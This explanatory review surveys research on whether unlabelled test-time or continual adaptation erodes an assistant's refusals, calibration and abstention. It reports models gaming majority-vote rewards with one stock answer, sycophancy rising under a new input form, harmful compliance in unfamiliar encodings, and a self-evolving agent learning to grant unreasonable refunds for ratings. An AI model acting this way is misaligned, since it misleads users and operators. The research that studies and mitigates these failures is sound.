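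The training was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on instruction-response pairs from six existing datasets of maths, general knowledge and everyday requests. The experiment therefore doesn't test updates from unlabelled data, though it does measure safety on old and new inputs under a large shift.

The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in per cent. Each harmful-answer rate comes from 100 harmful prompts, averaged over three runs.

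| Training | Harmful answers, ordinary text | Harmful answers, new form | School maths accuracy, new form |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmless examples only | 1.7 | 40.3 | 64.3 |
| With refusals in ordinary text | 1.7 | 38.3 | 64.0 |
| With refusals in the new form | 1.0 | 8.3 | 65.3 |

Before training, the model gave no harmful answers in the new form because it couldn't read the requests, and it couldn't do the maths either. After it learned the new form from harmless examples, its maths accuracy in that form was close to the 67.0% it scored on ordinary text, but it gave harmful answers to 40.3% of the harmful prompts.

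Most of the remaining 60% were not refusals. In one representative run, the model complied with 41 of the 100 prompts, refused 10, and gave unclear replies to 49. An operator who counted every reply without harmful content as a refusal would greatly overestimate the model's safety.

The evidence suggests that the model's refusals failed to extend to the new form of input, rather than that the training damaged them. On ordinary text, the model still gave harmful answers to only 1.7% of the prompts. Adding refusal examples in ordinary text hardly changed the rate of harmful answers in the new form, whereas adding the same examples in the new form cut it to 8.3% with no clear loss of ability.

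In a separate test, Li and colleagues put harmless examples of the new form into the prompts of two commercial models, without any training. Gemini 3 Flash went from 1% harmful answers on ordinary text to 11% in the new form, and Claude 4 Sonnet went from 0% to 28%. Because the models' weights didn't change, damage to the weights can't explain these increases.

The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests in ordinary text could still help if requests in other forms were first converted to ordinary text. When Li and colleagues trained the Llama model to restate each request this way before responding, the harmful-answer rate in the new form fell from 40.3% to 14.3%. For Gemma-7B, it fell from 49.3% to 20.7%. A support assistant might also benefit from translating Swahili messages into English before replying, though ordinary translation is a different task that this experiment didn't test.

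The paper's larger figures come from training that included harmful requests with compliant answers. When these made up 5% of the data, the Llama model's rate of harmful answers in the new form rose to 61.3%, and at 10% it reached 67.7%. After the same kind of training, GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, gave harmful answers to 13.3% of prompts in ordinary text and 74.3% in the new form. The 40.3% figure is the better comparison for a company that adapts its model on harmless traffic. The higher figures become relevant if attackers also write in the new form and the system trains on the model's compliant replies.

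Because harmful prompts and maths problems may be too different to compare, Li and colleagues wrote a harmless twin for each harmful prompt, with the same structure and about the same length. For example, a request for an article on trafficking endangered species became a request for an article on protecting them. The Llama model trained on the 10% mixture handled 91.7% of the harmless twins in ordinary text and 87.3% in the new form. It could therefore follow open-ended instructions nearly as well in the new form as in ordinary text, so the difficulty of the task doesn't explain the gap.

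The gap also appeared in sycophancy. GPT-4.1 mini, again after training with harmful examples, sided with the user against the reference answer 56.0% of the time in ordinary text and 70.3% in the new form. The gap was smaller in a three-turn jailbreak test, where the Llama model trained only on harmless examples failed 12.7% of the time in ordinary text and 15.3% in the new form, so one can't take the 40.3% as typical of every safety test.

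Unlabelled adaptation could plausibly produce the same problem, depending on the method. Majority voting would have trouble starting in a form where the model gets every answer wrong. Next-token prediction on incoming text could teach the model to read the new form without giving it any examples of refusal. Swahili is a milder case than an artificial rewriting, because the model has usually seen some Swahili in its original training and may already refuse many harmful requests in it. Li and colleagues say their conclusions apply most directly to the controlled setting and not to the full range of realistic user behaviour.

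### New languages

Evidence from real languages is closer to the support company's situation. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) adapted the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 Instruct models to Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo. They trained the models with next-token prediction on 200 million tokens of unlabelled text per language, then tested their safety in English.

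| Measure, averaged over the five languages | 7B: before | 7B: all weights updated | 13B: before | 13B: all weights updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension in the new language | 33.4% | 39.3% | 37.4% | 49.2% |
| Safety score in English | 85.1% | 79.7% | 82.1% | 73.7% |
| Following precise instructions in English | 67.5% | 45.6% | 76.3% | 44.8% |

Updating every weight lowered the English safety score by 5.4 points in the smaller model and 8.4 in the larger one. The models lost much more of their ability to follow precise instructions in English. One likely reason is that raw text lacks the markers that separate a user's message from the assistant's reply, so training on it pulls the model away from the chat format. Refusals seem to have degraded less than instruction-following, although the two scores measure different things and aren't directly comparable.

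Freezing the half of the weights that mattered most to the model's original abilities avoided the loss. The English safety scores ended at 85.0% and 80.5%, with similar gains in the new languages. Training on less text also reduced the loss. After full updates on 20 million tokens of Igbo, the 7B model still scored 83.5%.

Some of the measured decline in safety may reflect mixed-language replies rather than less safe ones. Two partly frozen variants of the 7B model, made with other rules for choosing which weights to freeze, mixed the new language into 6.4% and 16.9% of their replies to English instructions. If the fully updated models did the same during the safety tests, some of their replies may have been scored incorrectly.

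This experiment combines updates on unlabelled data with a real distribution shift and measures safety before and after, but not in the new languages. The 7B model became better at reading Igbo, but the results don't show whether it would refuse a harmful request in Igbo. The experiment by Li and colleagues is a reason not to assume that it would.

An earlier study by the same team, *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024), did test safety-related behaviour in the new language. The team adapted Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to seven languages, including Amharic, Bengali and Tamil. They added new tokens to each model's vocabulary and trained part of the network on up to 250,000 unlabelled documents per language. They then evaluated the models on translated versions of TruthfulQA and of two tests that check whether a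 model assigns higher probability to harmless sentences than to hateful ones.

The adapted models did better than the originals on both hate-speech tests. On TruthfulQA, Qwen improved, but Llama's score fell by an average of 14 points. Combining the adapted Llama's weights with the original's, and restoring the tokens that mark turns in a chat, changed this loss to a gain of 1.4 points.

However, moving back towards the original model lost some of the improvement on the hate-speech tests, because the original models scored worst on those tests in the new languages. A developer who tries to preserve the old model's behaviour may also preserve its poor performance in some languages.

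None of the three tests involves a harmful request, so they don't measure refusals. The two studies also used different models, languages and safety measures, so combining them wouldn't give a complete before-and-after comparison.

Work on deliberate safety training suggests that refusals need some data in the new language. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that safety training in only data-rich languages did worse than training that also included other languages, on both benchmarks and in both models tested. The paper concludes that data from data-rich languages contain useful safety knowledge, but that this knowledge doesn't reliably transfer to other languages without examples in them. Similarly, the refusal examples in Li and colleagues' experiment helped only when they appeared in the new form.

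Some safety does transfer between natural languages, though. In the joint government test that Vij and colleagues describe, the models kept most of their English safety in other languages without any adaptation. If a model already gives partial refusals in Swahili, an update can strengthen or weaken them, whereas Li and colleagues' model had to learn the new form from scratch.

### Medicine, law and finance

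A new subject changes the vocabulary and the kind of task but usually not the language. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned three models with 1 to 2.6 billion parameters on healthcare, legal and financial data, then gave them 200 harmful requests in plain English. The training data had labels, such as the correct options for medical exam questions, so the study tests a change of domain but not adaptation without labels.

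The attack success rate rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points among the models with safety training. The largest average rise was 10.3 points, for Gemma-2 2B after healthcare training. It also lost 5.6 to 6.9 points on TruthfulQA after healthcare or finance training, while Llama 3.2 1B gained about 2 points after legal or finance training. A result for one model therefore does not reliably predict the result for another, even with identical training data.

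More worryingly, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that refusal rates fell to between 62% and 67% on three safety benchmarks after fine-tuning on MedQA, a set of harmless medical exam questions also included in Paramkusham's healthcare data. The medical content probably wasn't the cause, since training on OpenOrca, a collection of general instructions, left refusal rates at 60.5% to 65.5%.

Differences in models and safety tests could explain why the two papers disagree. Scoring can also change results substantially. Paramkusham counted a reply as a refusal if a phrase such as "I cannot" appeared near its start. An earlier version of the scorer missed refusals written with curly apostrophes, which inflated Llama 3.2 1B's attack success rate several-fold and made its safety appear to collapse.

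These domain studies used general harmful requests. A hospital would also want to know whether its adapted assistant refuses to provide a dangerous prescription when the request looks like a colleague's note, because harmful requests there would take that form.

### Passing the old safety test

Suppose the support company updates its assistant on Swahili messages and reruns its English safety test. The assistant gives no harmful answers to 300 harmful prompts. If the prompts are a fair sample and the scoring is sound, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate of harmful answers to such prompts is below 1%. This is good evidence that the update didn't seriously damage English refusals, which is worth checking because full updates on unlabelled text can do such damage.

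The company can't infer much about Swahili. Li and colleagues' Llama model would have come close to passing the old test, with 1.7% harmful answers, while failing on 40.3% of prompts in the new form. If only a tenth of harmful requests arrived in that form, the overall rate would be

$$0.9\times 1.7\%+0.1\times 40.3\%\approx 5.6\%,$$

or more than three times what the old test showed.

A Swahili test from before the update isn't enough either, since the assistant may have passed it only because it understood Swahili poorly. The company needs to repeat the test after the update and use harmless requests to check that the assistant now understands the language. It also has to test sycophancy separately, because a good refusal score in either language is weak evidence about whether the assistant agrees with customers who are wrong.

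The English result still helps the company choose a remedy. If the assistant fails in both languages, the update has probably damaged its refusals, and the company could restore the old weights or limit how far the new ones move. If it passes in English and fails in Swahili, its refusals probably haven't extended to the new messages, and more English refusal examples are unlikely to help. Swahili ones might, but someone would have to find or write harmful requests in Swahili and label them as requests to refuse, which is work the company had hoped to avoid.

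## Does the model stay calibrated and willing to say it does not know?

Training a model on its own answers tends to make it more certain, whether or not it becomes more accurate. The effect was modest in one careful experiment but extreme in long runs that reward agreement, where models ended up giving the same wrong answer to many questions. Some methods can improve calibration on new inputs without labels. There is less evidence on whether an adapted model still says "I don't know", and the clearest measurements come from training with correct answers.

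### Why rewarding agreement produces certainty

A model's confidence can mean the number it states, the probability it assigns to its answer, or the share of its sampled answers that agree. The example here uses the last definition.

Suppose the support assistant gets 100 questions, each with two plausible answers. On 50 of them it gives one answer in 80% of its samples, and on the other 50 it gives one answer in 60%. Suppose also that it starts out perfectly calibrated, so its more common answer is right on 40 of the first 50 questions and 30 of the second 50. A single sampled answer is then right 60% of the time:

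$$0.5\,(0.8^2+0.2^2)+0.5\,(0.6^2+0.4^2)=0.60.$$

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, define it by sorting $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averaging the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{Acc}(B_m)-\text{Conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Now train the assistant until it always gives its majority answer.

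| | Confidence | Share of all answers | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Before | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Before | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Before | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| After | 100% | 100% | 70% |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, but ECE rises from 0 to $|0.70-1.00|=0.30$. The company also can no longer use agreement between drafts to identify doubtful answers. If it used to pass a question to a human whenever fewer than six of eight drafts agreed, it now passes none, because all eight always agree. The 30 wrong answers go straight to customers.

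Taking more votes doesn't help with those 30. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* shows that extra votes make the majority steadier but can't correct it when the model's more common answer is wrong. Confidence rewards have the same problem. He and colleagues showed that these rewards also sharpen the model's initial preferences, whether right or wrong.

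Correct labels don't prevent overconfidence either. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that rewarding whole answers for being correct inherently produces it. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that after labelled training with GRPO, the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave to right and wrong responses moved closer together. Without labels, though, the assistant becomes certain of wrong answers to the 30 questions. With labels it could at least learn the right answers, and its certainty would then be justified.

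The example assumes that training continues to its limit, but real runs usually stop earlier. Training on one question can also change the majority answer to another.

### Five rounds of self-training

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, studied a simpler loop without votes. Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 trivia questions, trained on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. They tested the model on 600 multiple-choice exam questions, a different kind of question from those it trained on.

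The original model was badly overconfident: its average confidence was 96.3%, but its accuracy was 57.3%. Confidence had almost no room to rise, and raw ECE would have hidden most of the change. Sumit and colleagues therefore first corrected the original model by fitting a temperature, a single number that divides the model's scores before they become probabilities. They applied the same temperature after the fifth round.

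Accuracy hardly changed, ending at 56.7%, but average confidence now exceeded it by 4.9 points. Accuracy fell most, from 86.7% to 80.0%, on the fifth of questions where the model was most confident. This drop matters more than the average if a company uses confident answers without reviewing them.

Training on plain samples shouldn't sharpen a model on average, so Sumit and colleagues looked for another cause. They traced the sharpening to two ordinary design choices, training on each answer twice and never sampling the least likely tokens. Together these cut the entropy of the model's generated answers by 60% over four rounds. When they instead made one pass over unrestricted samples, entropy stayed flat, though they ran this version only once. That model still became underconfident on the exam questions, by 7.3 points, so an operator can't infer from steady entropy in the assistant's replies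 that its calibration has held elsewhere.

Selecting training answers by confidence seems to make calibration worse. When the model trained only on the half of its answers it was surest of, its confidence ended 4.6 points too high, compared with 0.3 points too low when it trained on a random half. The 4.6-point figure comes from a single run.

Much of this drift is easy to reverse. Without using new labels, Sumit and colleagues chose a new temperature after each round so that the average entropy of the model's predictions matched that of the corrected original on the same questions. In one variant that had become badly underconfident, this reduced ECE from 0.147 to 0.094. Refitting the temperature with labels reduced it to 0.091.

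It assumes that the original model was calibrated on those questions, and checking this required labels. A company with only English labels would have to assume that the temperature fitted on English also suits Swahili. Sumit and colleagues tried to extend the study to Bangla, but a software default removed the question from 75% of the prompts that included a passage, so they excluded the Bangla results.

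Models that match images with text show a similar pattern. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) studied two test-time methods, TPT and TDA, that make predictions more certain on some images and less certain on others. Restoring the lost uncertainty brought expected calibration error down to about 5%, while correcting only the predictions that had become less certain left it at 9% to 12%. Neither method changes the main network's weights, so this is only indirect evidence about updates that change them.

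### When every sample agrees

Majority-vote training can fail more drastically. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on about 17,000 competition problems. Accuracy on other tests rose for roughly 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as the model's reward for agreeing with itself rose sharply. The model had begun producing near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. With nearly complete agreement and collapsed accuracy, it was about as badly calibrated as a model can be.

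In a similar run, the model reasoned correctly but gave the wrong final answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two outputs from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. One correctly calculates that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, and the other derives the right formula for the top speed of a wheel. Both give 0 as the final answer, and both earn the full reward. A user who reads only the last line would see the invented answer and miss the correct one.

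*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that the accuracy of the majority answers declined steadily before performance dropped sharply, which might give an operator some warning. Masking the wrong majority answers kept training stable, but identifying them requires true labels. *Co-rewarding* (2025) avoided the sharp drop by using rephrased versions of each question, which makes it harder for a model to earn reward by settling on one stock answer.

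Calibration can fail even when accuracy holds. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on just the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its accuracy held, but it ended up giving a single response to nearly every problem. Zuo and colleagues had reported 40.2% accuracy for the same model on the same problems after TTRL. If nearly all of the model's samples agreed in that experiment too, its sampled confidence was near 100% and its expected calibration error was about 0.6. This is an estimate because it combines figures from two experiments, but it suggests that small-scale test-time training can keep accuracy stable without preserving calibration.

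### Keeping the original vote shares

In the example of the 100 questions, an 80% majority was right 80% of the time, so the original votes contained the information needed for calibration. Majority-vote training trains the model only on the winning answer, so the size of the majority is lost.

Zhang and colleagues' method, TTCL, keeps the margin. The model writes an answer $a_i$ and then states a confidence $c_i$. The answer earns the usual majority-vote reward, and the stated confidence earns

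$$r_i^{\text{cal}}=-(c_i-\tilde p_i)^2,$$

where $\tilde p_i$ is the share of samples that gave the same answer. If five of eight drafts say that an invoice comes to 1,200 shillings, the target confidence for that answer is 0.625.

Taking $\tilde p_i$ from the current samples would eventually fail, because agreement rises during training and raises the target with it. Zhang and colleagues describe the end state as a model giving the same incorrect answer with a confidence approaching 1. To prevent this, they store the vote shares from before training and move them only 1% of the way towards the new shares after each pass through the data. In the example, an assistant with stored shares of 80% and 60% would reach 70% accuracy with an average stated confidence of 70%, and its ECE would be zero.

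On NQ, a set of factual questions, Qwen3-4B ended with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.836 when the majority answer was the target for both correctness and confidence, and 0.155 when vote shares set the confidence target. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 10.9% and 10.6%. Rewarding only agreement also left the model much worse calibrated than the full method.

Another experiment tested a real change of subject. Qwen3-8B first learned to state calibrated confidence on maths problems, using correct answers, and TTCL was then applied to other tests without labels.

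| Test | ECE: original | After labelled maths training | After TTCL on the test questions | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC (maths) | 0.338 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 89.4% |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 0.735 | 0.599 | 0.426 | 29.3% |
| NQ (facts) | 0.873 | 0.730 | 0.290 | 15.0% |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.906 | 0.768 | 0.270 | 3.9% |

Calibration learned on maths mostly failed to carry over to factual questions, but updating the model on unlabelled questions recovered a good part of it. This is direct evidence that adaptation can improve an honesty behaviour under a shift, but it covers only the new inputs, and the model was tested on the same questions it had adapted to. Zhang and colleagues found that task scores on five other benchmarks stayed about the same, but those scores don't show whether the model was still calibrated on maths after adapting to facts.

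The method's guarantee has a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues prove that their training objective differs from the ideal one by at most $2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the average difference between an answer's vote share and its true chance of being correct. The bound is useful only if vote shares are already close to those true chances. If the assistant repeats an outdated refund rule in 95% of its samples, TTCL teaches it to state that rule with 95% confidence. Pres and colleagues, who favour training for consistency, note that calibration is unlike their other examples because the model can't work out for itself which of its answers are correct.

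Better calibration doesn't stop a model from inventing facts. Qwen3-4B originally got 1.4% of SimpleQA right with an ECE of 0.912, which puts its average stated confidence at about 90%. After TTCL it still got only 2.4% right, but its ECE fell to 0.081, so its average confidence was at most about 10%. The company could replace low-confidence answers with "I don't know" if it could choose a sensible cut-off for its own customers.

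### How a vote treats "I don't know"

Suppose a customer asks what a repair will cost, and the company hasn't set a price. The assistant drafts eight replies. Five say "I don't know", two say 1,200 shillings and one says 900. Whether training rewards the honest reply depends on the parser. The table uses GRPO's formula for the advantages.

| Treatment of "I don't know" | Winning answer | Advantage of "I don't know" | Advantage of 1,200 |
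|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as one answer | "I don't know", 5 votes | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Ignored, because the parser finds no answer | 1,200, 2 votes | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Counts as five answers, because the wording varies | 1,200, 2 votes | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Counts as one answer, but only numeric majorities earn rewards | "I don't know", 5 votes | 0 | 0 |

Shafayat and colleagues used a version of the second rule. They held the vote only among replies with an extractable answer, and dropped a question if no reply had one. If the parser does not accept "I don't know" as an answer, that reply can never win the vote, and training can reinforce an invented price even when five of the eight replies honestly abstain.

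The first rule seems better. As with refusals, "I don't know" can then win with only three of eight votes if the other answers scatter, which is sensible when the model is guessing. But the rule could also encourage a model to say "I don't know" to everything, since its answers would then always match, like those of the model that answers 0 to everything. A confidence reward may also favour "I don't know", since a short stock phrase probably has lower entropy than a worked answer. These are inferences from how the rewards work, and checking them would require an experiment that counts abstentions on both answerable and unanswerable questions.

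The best evidence on abstention comes from training on labelled data. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 maths problems with known answers. A correct answer scored 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both scored 0, so a guess with any chance of being right had a higher expected reward than abstaining. On unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct said "I don't know" 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards, even though every prompt told it to give that reply if it didn't know. The other three models also abstained less after training.

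Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarding "I don't know" on those, raised the figure to 85%. The effect carried over to a different subject. The same model abstained on 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, compared with 9% after ordinary training.

This lowered accuracy on questions that do have answers. It fell from 90% to 85% on school maths, and one of the four models lost 10 points on a set of competition problems. Song and colleagues didn't report how much of the drop came from needless abstention. Some of it may have, because about 13% of the altered problems in a sample they checked by hand were not properly unanswerable.

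Majority voting creates much the same incentive as Song and colleagues' reward whenever the parser ignores "I don't know", so a similar fall in abstention is likely. Their remedy is harder to copy because it requires knowing which questions have no answer, and live messages don't come with that information.

### Can coherence recover what a model knows?

The hopeful case for learning honesty without labels relies on agreement between a model's judgements across many questions, whereas majority voting compares several answers to one question. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) takes this approach, on the theory that true claims support one another.

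Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), takes a set of claims $x_i$ and searches for labels $y_i$, true or false, that score well on

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-\mathcal I(D).$$

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. The penalty $\mathcal I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both labelled true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and the penalty. The search starts from about eight random labels. It then picks a claim, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labels, and repairs any contradiction. It keeps the change if the score improves, and occasionally if it doesn't, to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum. Finally, the model trains on the resulting labels.

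On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 70B reached 90.9% accuracy at telling true claims from false ones, compared with 92.0% after training on the correct labels. Labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o gave 81.9%. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, so the score should have been much lower if coherence had simply picked out popular belief. Wen and colleagues can't rule out that the model saw the benchmark in its original training, although they give some evidence against this.

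They also used a variant of ICM to label which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest, then trained an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet with those labels. On average it matched an assistant trained on human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. Another of Anthropic's reward models produced the scores. Both assistants started from a model without safety training, so this shows that training without human labels can create good behaviour, but not that it preserves good behaviour a model already has.

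Maximising coherence can also produce the wrong labels. Without the penalty for contradictions, ICM almost always gave every pair the same label when judging which of two replies was better, which is perfectly predictable but useless. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance, because the model did not associate quality with the sun.

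A more worrying possibility is that a set of labels could be coherent, prominent in the model and false. Farquhar and others argue that many features besides knowledge satisfy simple consistency checks. Wen and colleagues cite this argument but believe that mutual prediction deals with the problem, and the TruthfulQA result supports them. However, when they used ICM's labels as examples in a prompt, the results were better than with labels that had the same number of random errors, probably because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding. The errors that remain in ICM's labels may also fit that understanding, which would make them hard to spot.

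*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of when to trust such methods. It treats coherence as a preference for labels to which the pretrained model assigns high probability, and argues that this model is the best available guide because its training text approximates the data as a whole. That argument is weakest where the training text is sparse or comes from a different setting. For example, a model trained mostly on European text could produce claims about refund rights that support one another but are wrong in Kenya.

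## What keeps safety in place when updates continue?

The most successful safeguards keep the model close to its original version by restoring old weights, limiting changes in its predictions, or retraining it on old safety examples. Without such a safeguard, an update method that works well for a few rounds can later leave the model worse than if it had never been updated. The longest experiments measured the accuracy of image classifiers, and the best comparison of safeguards for refusals used a single round of supervised fine-tuning. Neither quite matches the support company's case, which would involve updating an assistant month after month on unlabelled messages.

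### Collapse after many rounds

Early tests of unsupervised adaptation usually presented each kind of image once. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, ran the same stream of images 20 times, much as a surveillance camera records the same lighting conditions day after day. They used corrupted photographs from CIFAR-10-C, ordered so that images of the same class tended to arrive together. With a method called RoTTA, the model's error was 24.6% on the first pass, compared with 43.5% without adaptation. By the seventh pass its error was higher than without adaptation, and by the twentieth it was 70.3%. The model had begun to label almost every animal a deer and most vehicles aeroplanes.

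To explain the collapse, Hoang and colleagues simulated a classifier that sorts numbers into two groups, centred on 0 and 2. It starts with the right centres and updates them using its own labels. At each step, the simulation moves 10% of the numbers correctly placed in the upper group into the lower one. These numbers pull the estimated lower centre upwards, so the classifier puts more of the upper group in the lower one, until it puts everything there.

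Let $D$ be the distance between the true centres, $d$ the distance from the estimated lower centre to the true upper one, and $\epsilon$ the share of numbers in the classifier's lower group that belong in the upper one. Their theorem implies that $d$ shrinks on average whenever

$$\epsilon>1-\frac{d}{D}.$$

At the start $d=D$, so any error moves the centre. If the error rate $\epsilon$ stayed at 0.1, the guarantee would no longer hold once $d$ had shrunk to $0.9D$. A full collapse requires the error rate to keep rising, which it does because a misplaced centre produces more wrong labels.

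Short tests can miss the loss of accuracy that continued updates cause. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a stream of 7.5 million images in which one kind of corruption gradually turns into another. All but one of the leading methods they tested ended up less accurate than the unadapted model. ETA, one of the methods that failed, had scored 43.8% on an older benchmark a tenth as long, where the unadapted model scored 18.0%. On the medium-difficulty version of the long stream, ETA scored 1.1%, compared with 17.3% for the unadapted model.

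An attacker can also cause the decline. *Uncovering the Risk of Model Collapsing in Self-Supervised Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) describes a simple scheme in which malicious inputs silently degrade a model that learns from its own predictions.

### Language agents that train themselves

For language models, the closest evidence on repeated updates comes from self-evolving agents, which change their own weights, memory or tools as they work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* followed two 7B Qwen models as they trained on coding tasks they had set themselves. It tested the models on harmful requests every 10 steps for 200 steps, and safety declined gradually throughout, although the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

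Safety training after self-training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original rate. That model started as a base model, so the result is weaker evidence about refusals that a developer has deliberately trained. Coding tasks also differ from billing questions in that software can check the code by running it.

*SEABench* (2026) argues that earlier comparisons of agents before and after self-evolution don't show that self-evolution caused the failures, rather than chance or some other factor. The steady decline over 200 steps makes chance an unlikely explanation. But any 200 steps of training might have caused the same decline, which a run with random rewards could test.

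The decline can be sudden. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, reports cases in which small losses build up to a threshold and safety then collapses. *Your Agent May Misevolve* describes a simulated customer-service agent that behaved well until round 60 and then suddenly became unsafe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings.

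That agent's weights never changed, because it learned by storing past experiences in memory. In another experiment, a 480B Qwen coding agent stored lessons from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. Its refusal rate on harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also found that experience from harmless tasks alone made agents less safe. If the support assistant has a memory as well as adaptable weights, restoring the weights won't restore its memory, so the company has to test the two together.

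Antonelli and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no dedicated commercial interface for test-time training was available, and that researchers were using fine-tuning services such as Tinker instead. Tinker's customers choose settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps. The provider of such a service controls the training procedure but not the data, so it needs safeguards that work on anything a customer uploads, including the model's own answers.

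### Restoring the original weights

The simplest safeguard is to discard the updates periodically. Press and colleagues' method, RDumb, adapts a classifier for 1,000 batches of 64 images, restores the original weights, and starts again. The table compares RDumb with other methods on the medium-difficulty stream. All the adaptation methods in the table lower the entropy of the model's predictions.

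| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 17.3% |
| Tent: changes only the normalisation layers | 1.4% |
| ETA: also filters out uncertain and repetitive predictions | 1.1% |
| EATA: the same filter, plus a penalty for moving the weights | 35.4% |
| RDumb: the same filter, plus full resets | 38.9% |

Partial resets were not enough. A method called CoTTA restores 0.1% of the weights at every step, and it scored 7.7%.

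Full resets also discard anything useful the model has learned. On the CIFAR-10-C stream that Hoang and colleagues repeated, RDumb's average error was 31.9% and did not get worse with time, but Hoang and colleagues' own method averaged 22.8%. The reset interval also matters, because damage can build up if it is too long and the model has little time to adapt if it is too short. Press and colleagues chose their interval using kinds of corruption set aside for tuning. A company with no labelled Swahili messages would have less evidence for choosing an interval.

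Resetting the model after every request prevents changes from building up, but it doesn't protect the request being answered. In Antonelli and colleagues' tests, each update on a plain harmful request lasted for only one reply. Yet after two training steps, the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer from Llama3 8B in ten attempts rose from 2% to 24%.

### Staying close to the original model

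Many image methods use two copies of the model. A "teacher" provides the training signal for a "student", and after each step the system moves the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's:

$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}_n=m\,\theta^{\text{teacher}}_{n-1}+(1-m)\,\theta^{\text{student}}_n.$$

Averaging makes the teacher steadier than the student, but the original weights' share of the teacher still shrinks with every update. After $n$ steps, that share is $m^n$. With the common setting $m=0.999$, it falls to 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 5,000. The rest comes from student weights trained partly on wrong labels.

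Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, tested a teacher that never changes. On 20 repeats of ImageNet-C, with one common training objective, a student reached 31.3% accuracy with this frozen teacher and 7.9% with one that kept changing, while the unadapted model scored 18.0%. They then tested four published methods on five long benchmarks with two batch sizes. Accuracy ended at least one point below the unadapted model in 21 of 40 cases with changing teachers and in three of 40 with frozen ones.

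Freezing the teacher can also lower a model's performance. CoTTA scored 52.8% on the repeated ImageNet-C stream with its usual teacher and 35.4% with a frozen one. However, in a test with 100 repeats, even a teacher that was updated very slowly eventually performed much worse than the frozen one.

Language-model training more often uses a KL penalty, which grows as the updated model's predictions move away from a reference model's. Hoang and colleagues tested an equivalent term on images and compared it with a penalty on the distance between the old and new weights. The figures are average errors over 20 passes.

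| Safeguard | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5% | 82.0% |
| Adaptation without a penalty | 42.6% | 93.4% |
| Fixed penalty on weights | 42.0% | 92.9% |
| Penalty on predictions | 25.4% | 68.1% |
| Full method | 22.8% | 60.5% |

The full method also adjusts the strength of the weight penalty and the speed of updates as the model drifts. The weight penalty alone did almost nothing here, although EATA's worked well in Press and colleagues' experiment. When Hoang and colleagues ran EATA on their own ImageNet-C stream, its error rose from 60.4% on the first pass to 99.0% on the twentieth, probably because the images arrived grouped by class. The success of their own method also seems to depend on the stream. They reported an error of 64% on Press and colleagues' kind of stream, against 83% without adaptation, but Sójka and colleagues measured an accuracy of only 13.4%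 on another, below the unadapted model's 16.8%.

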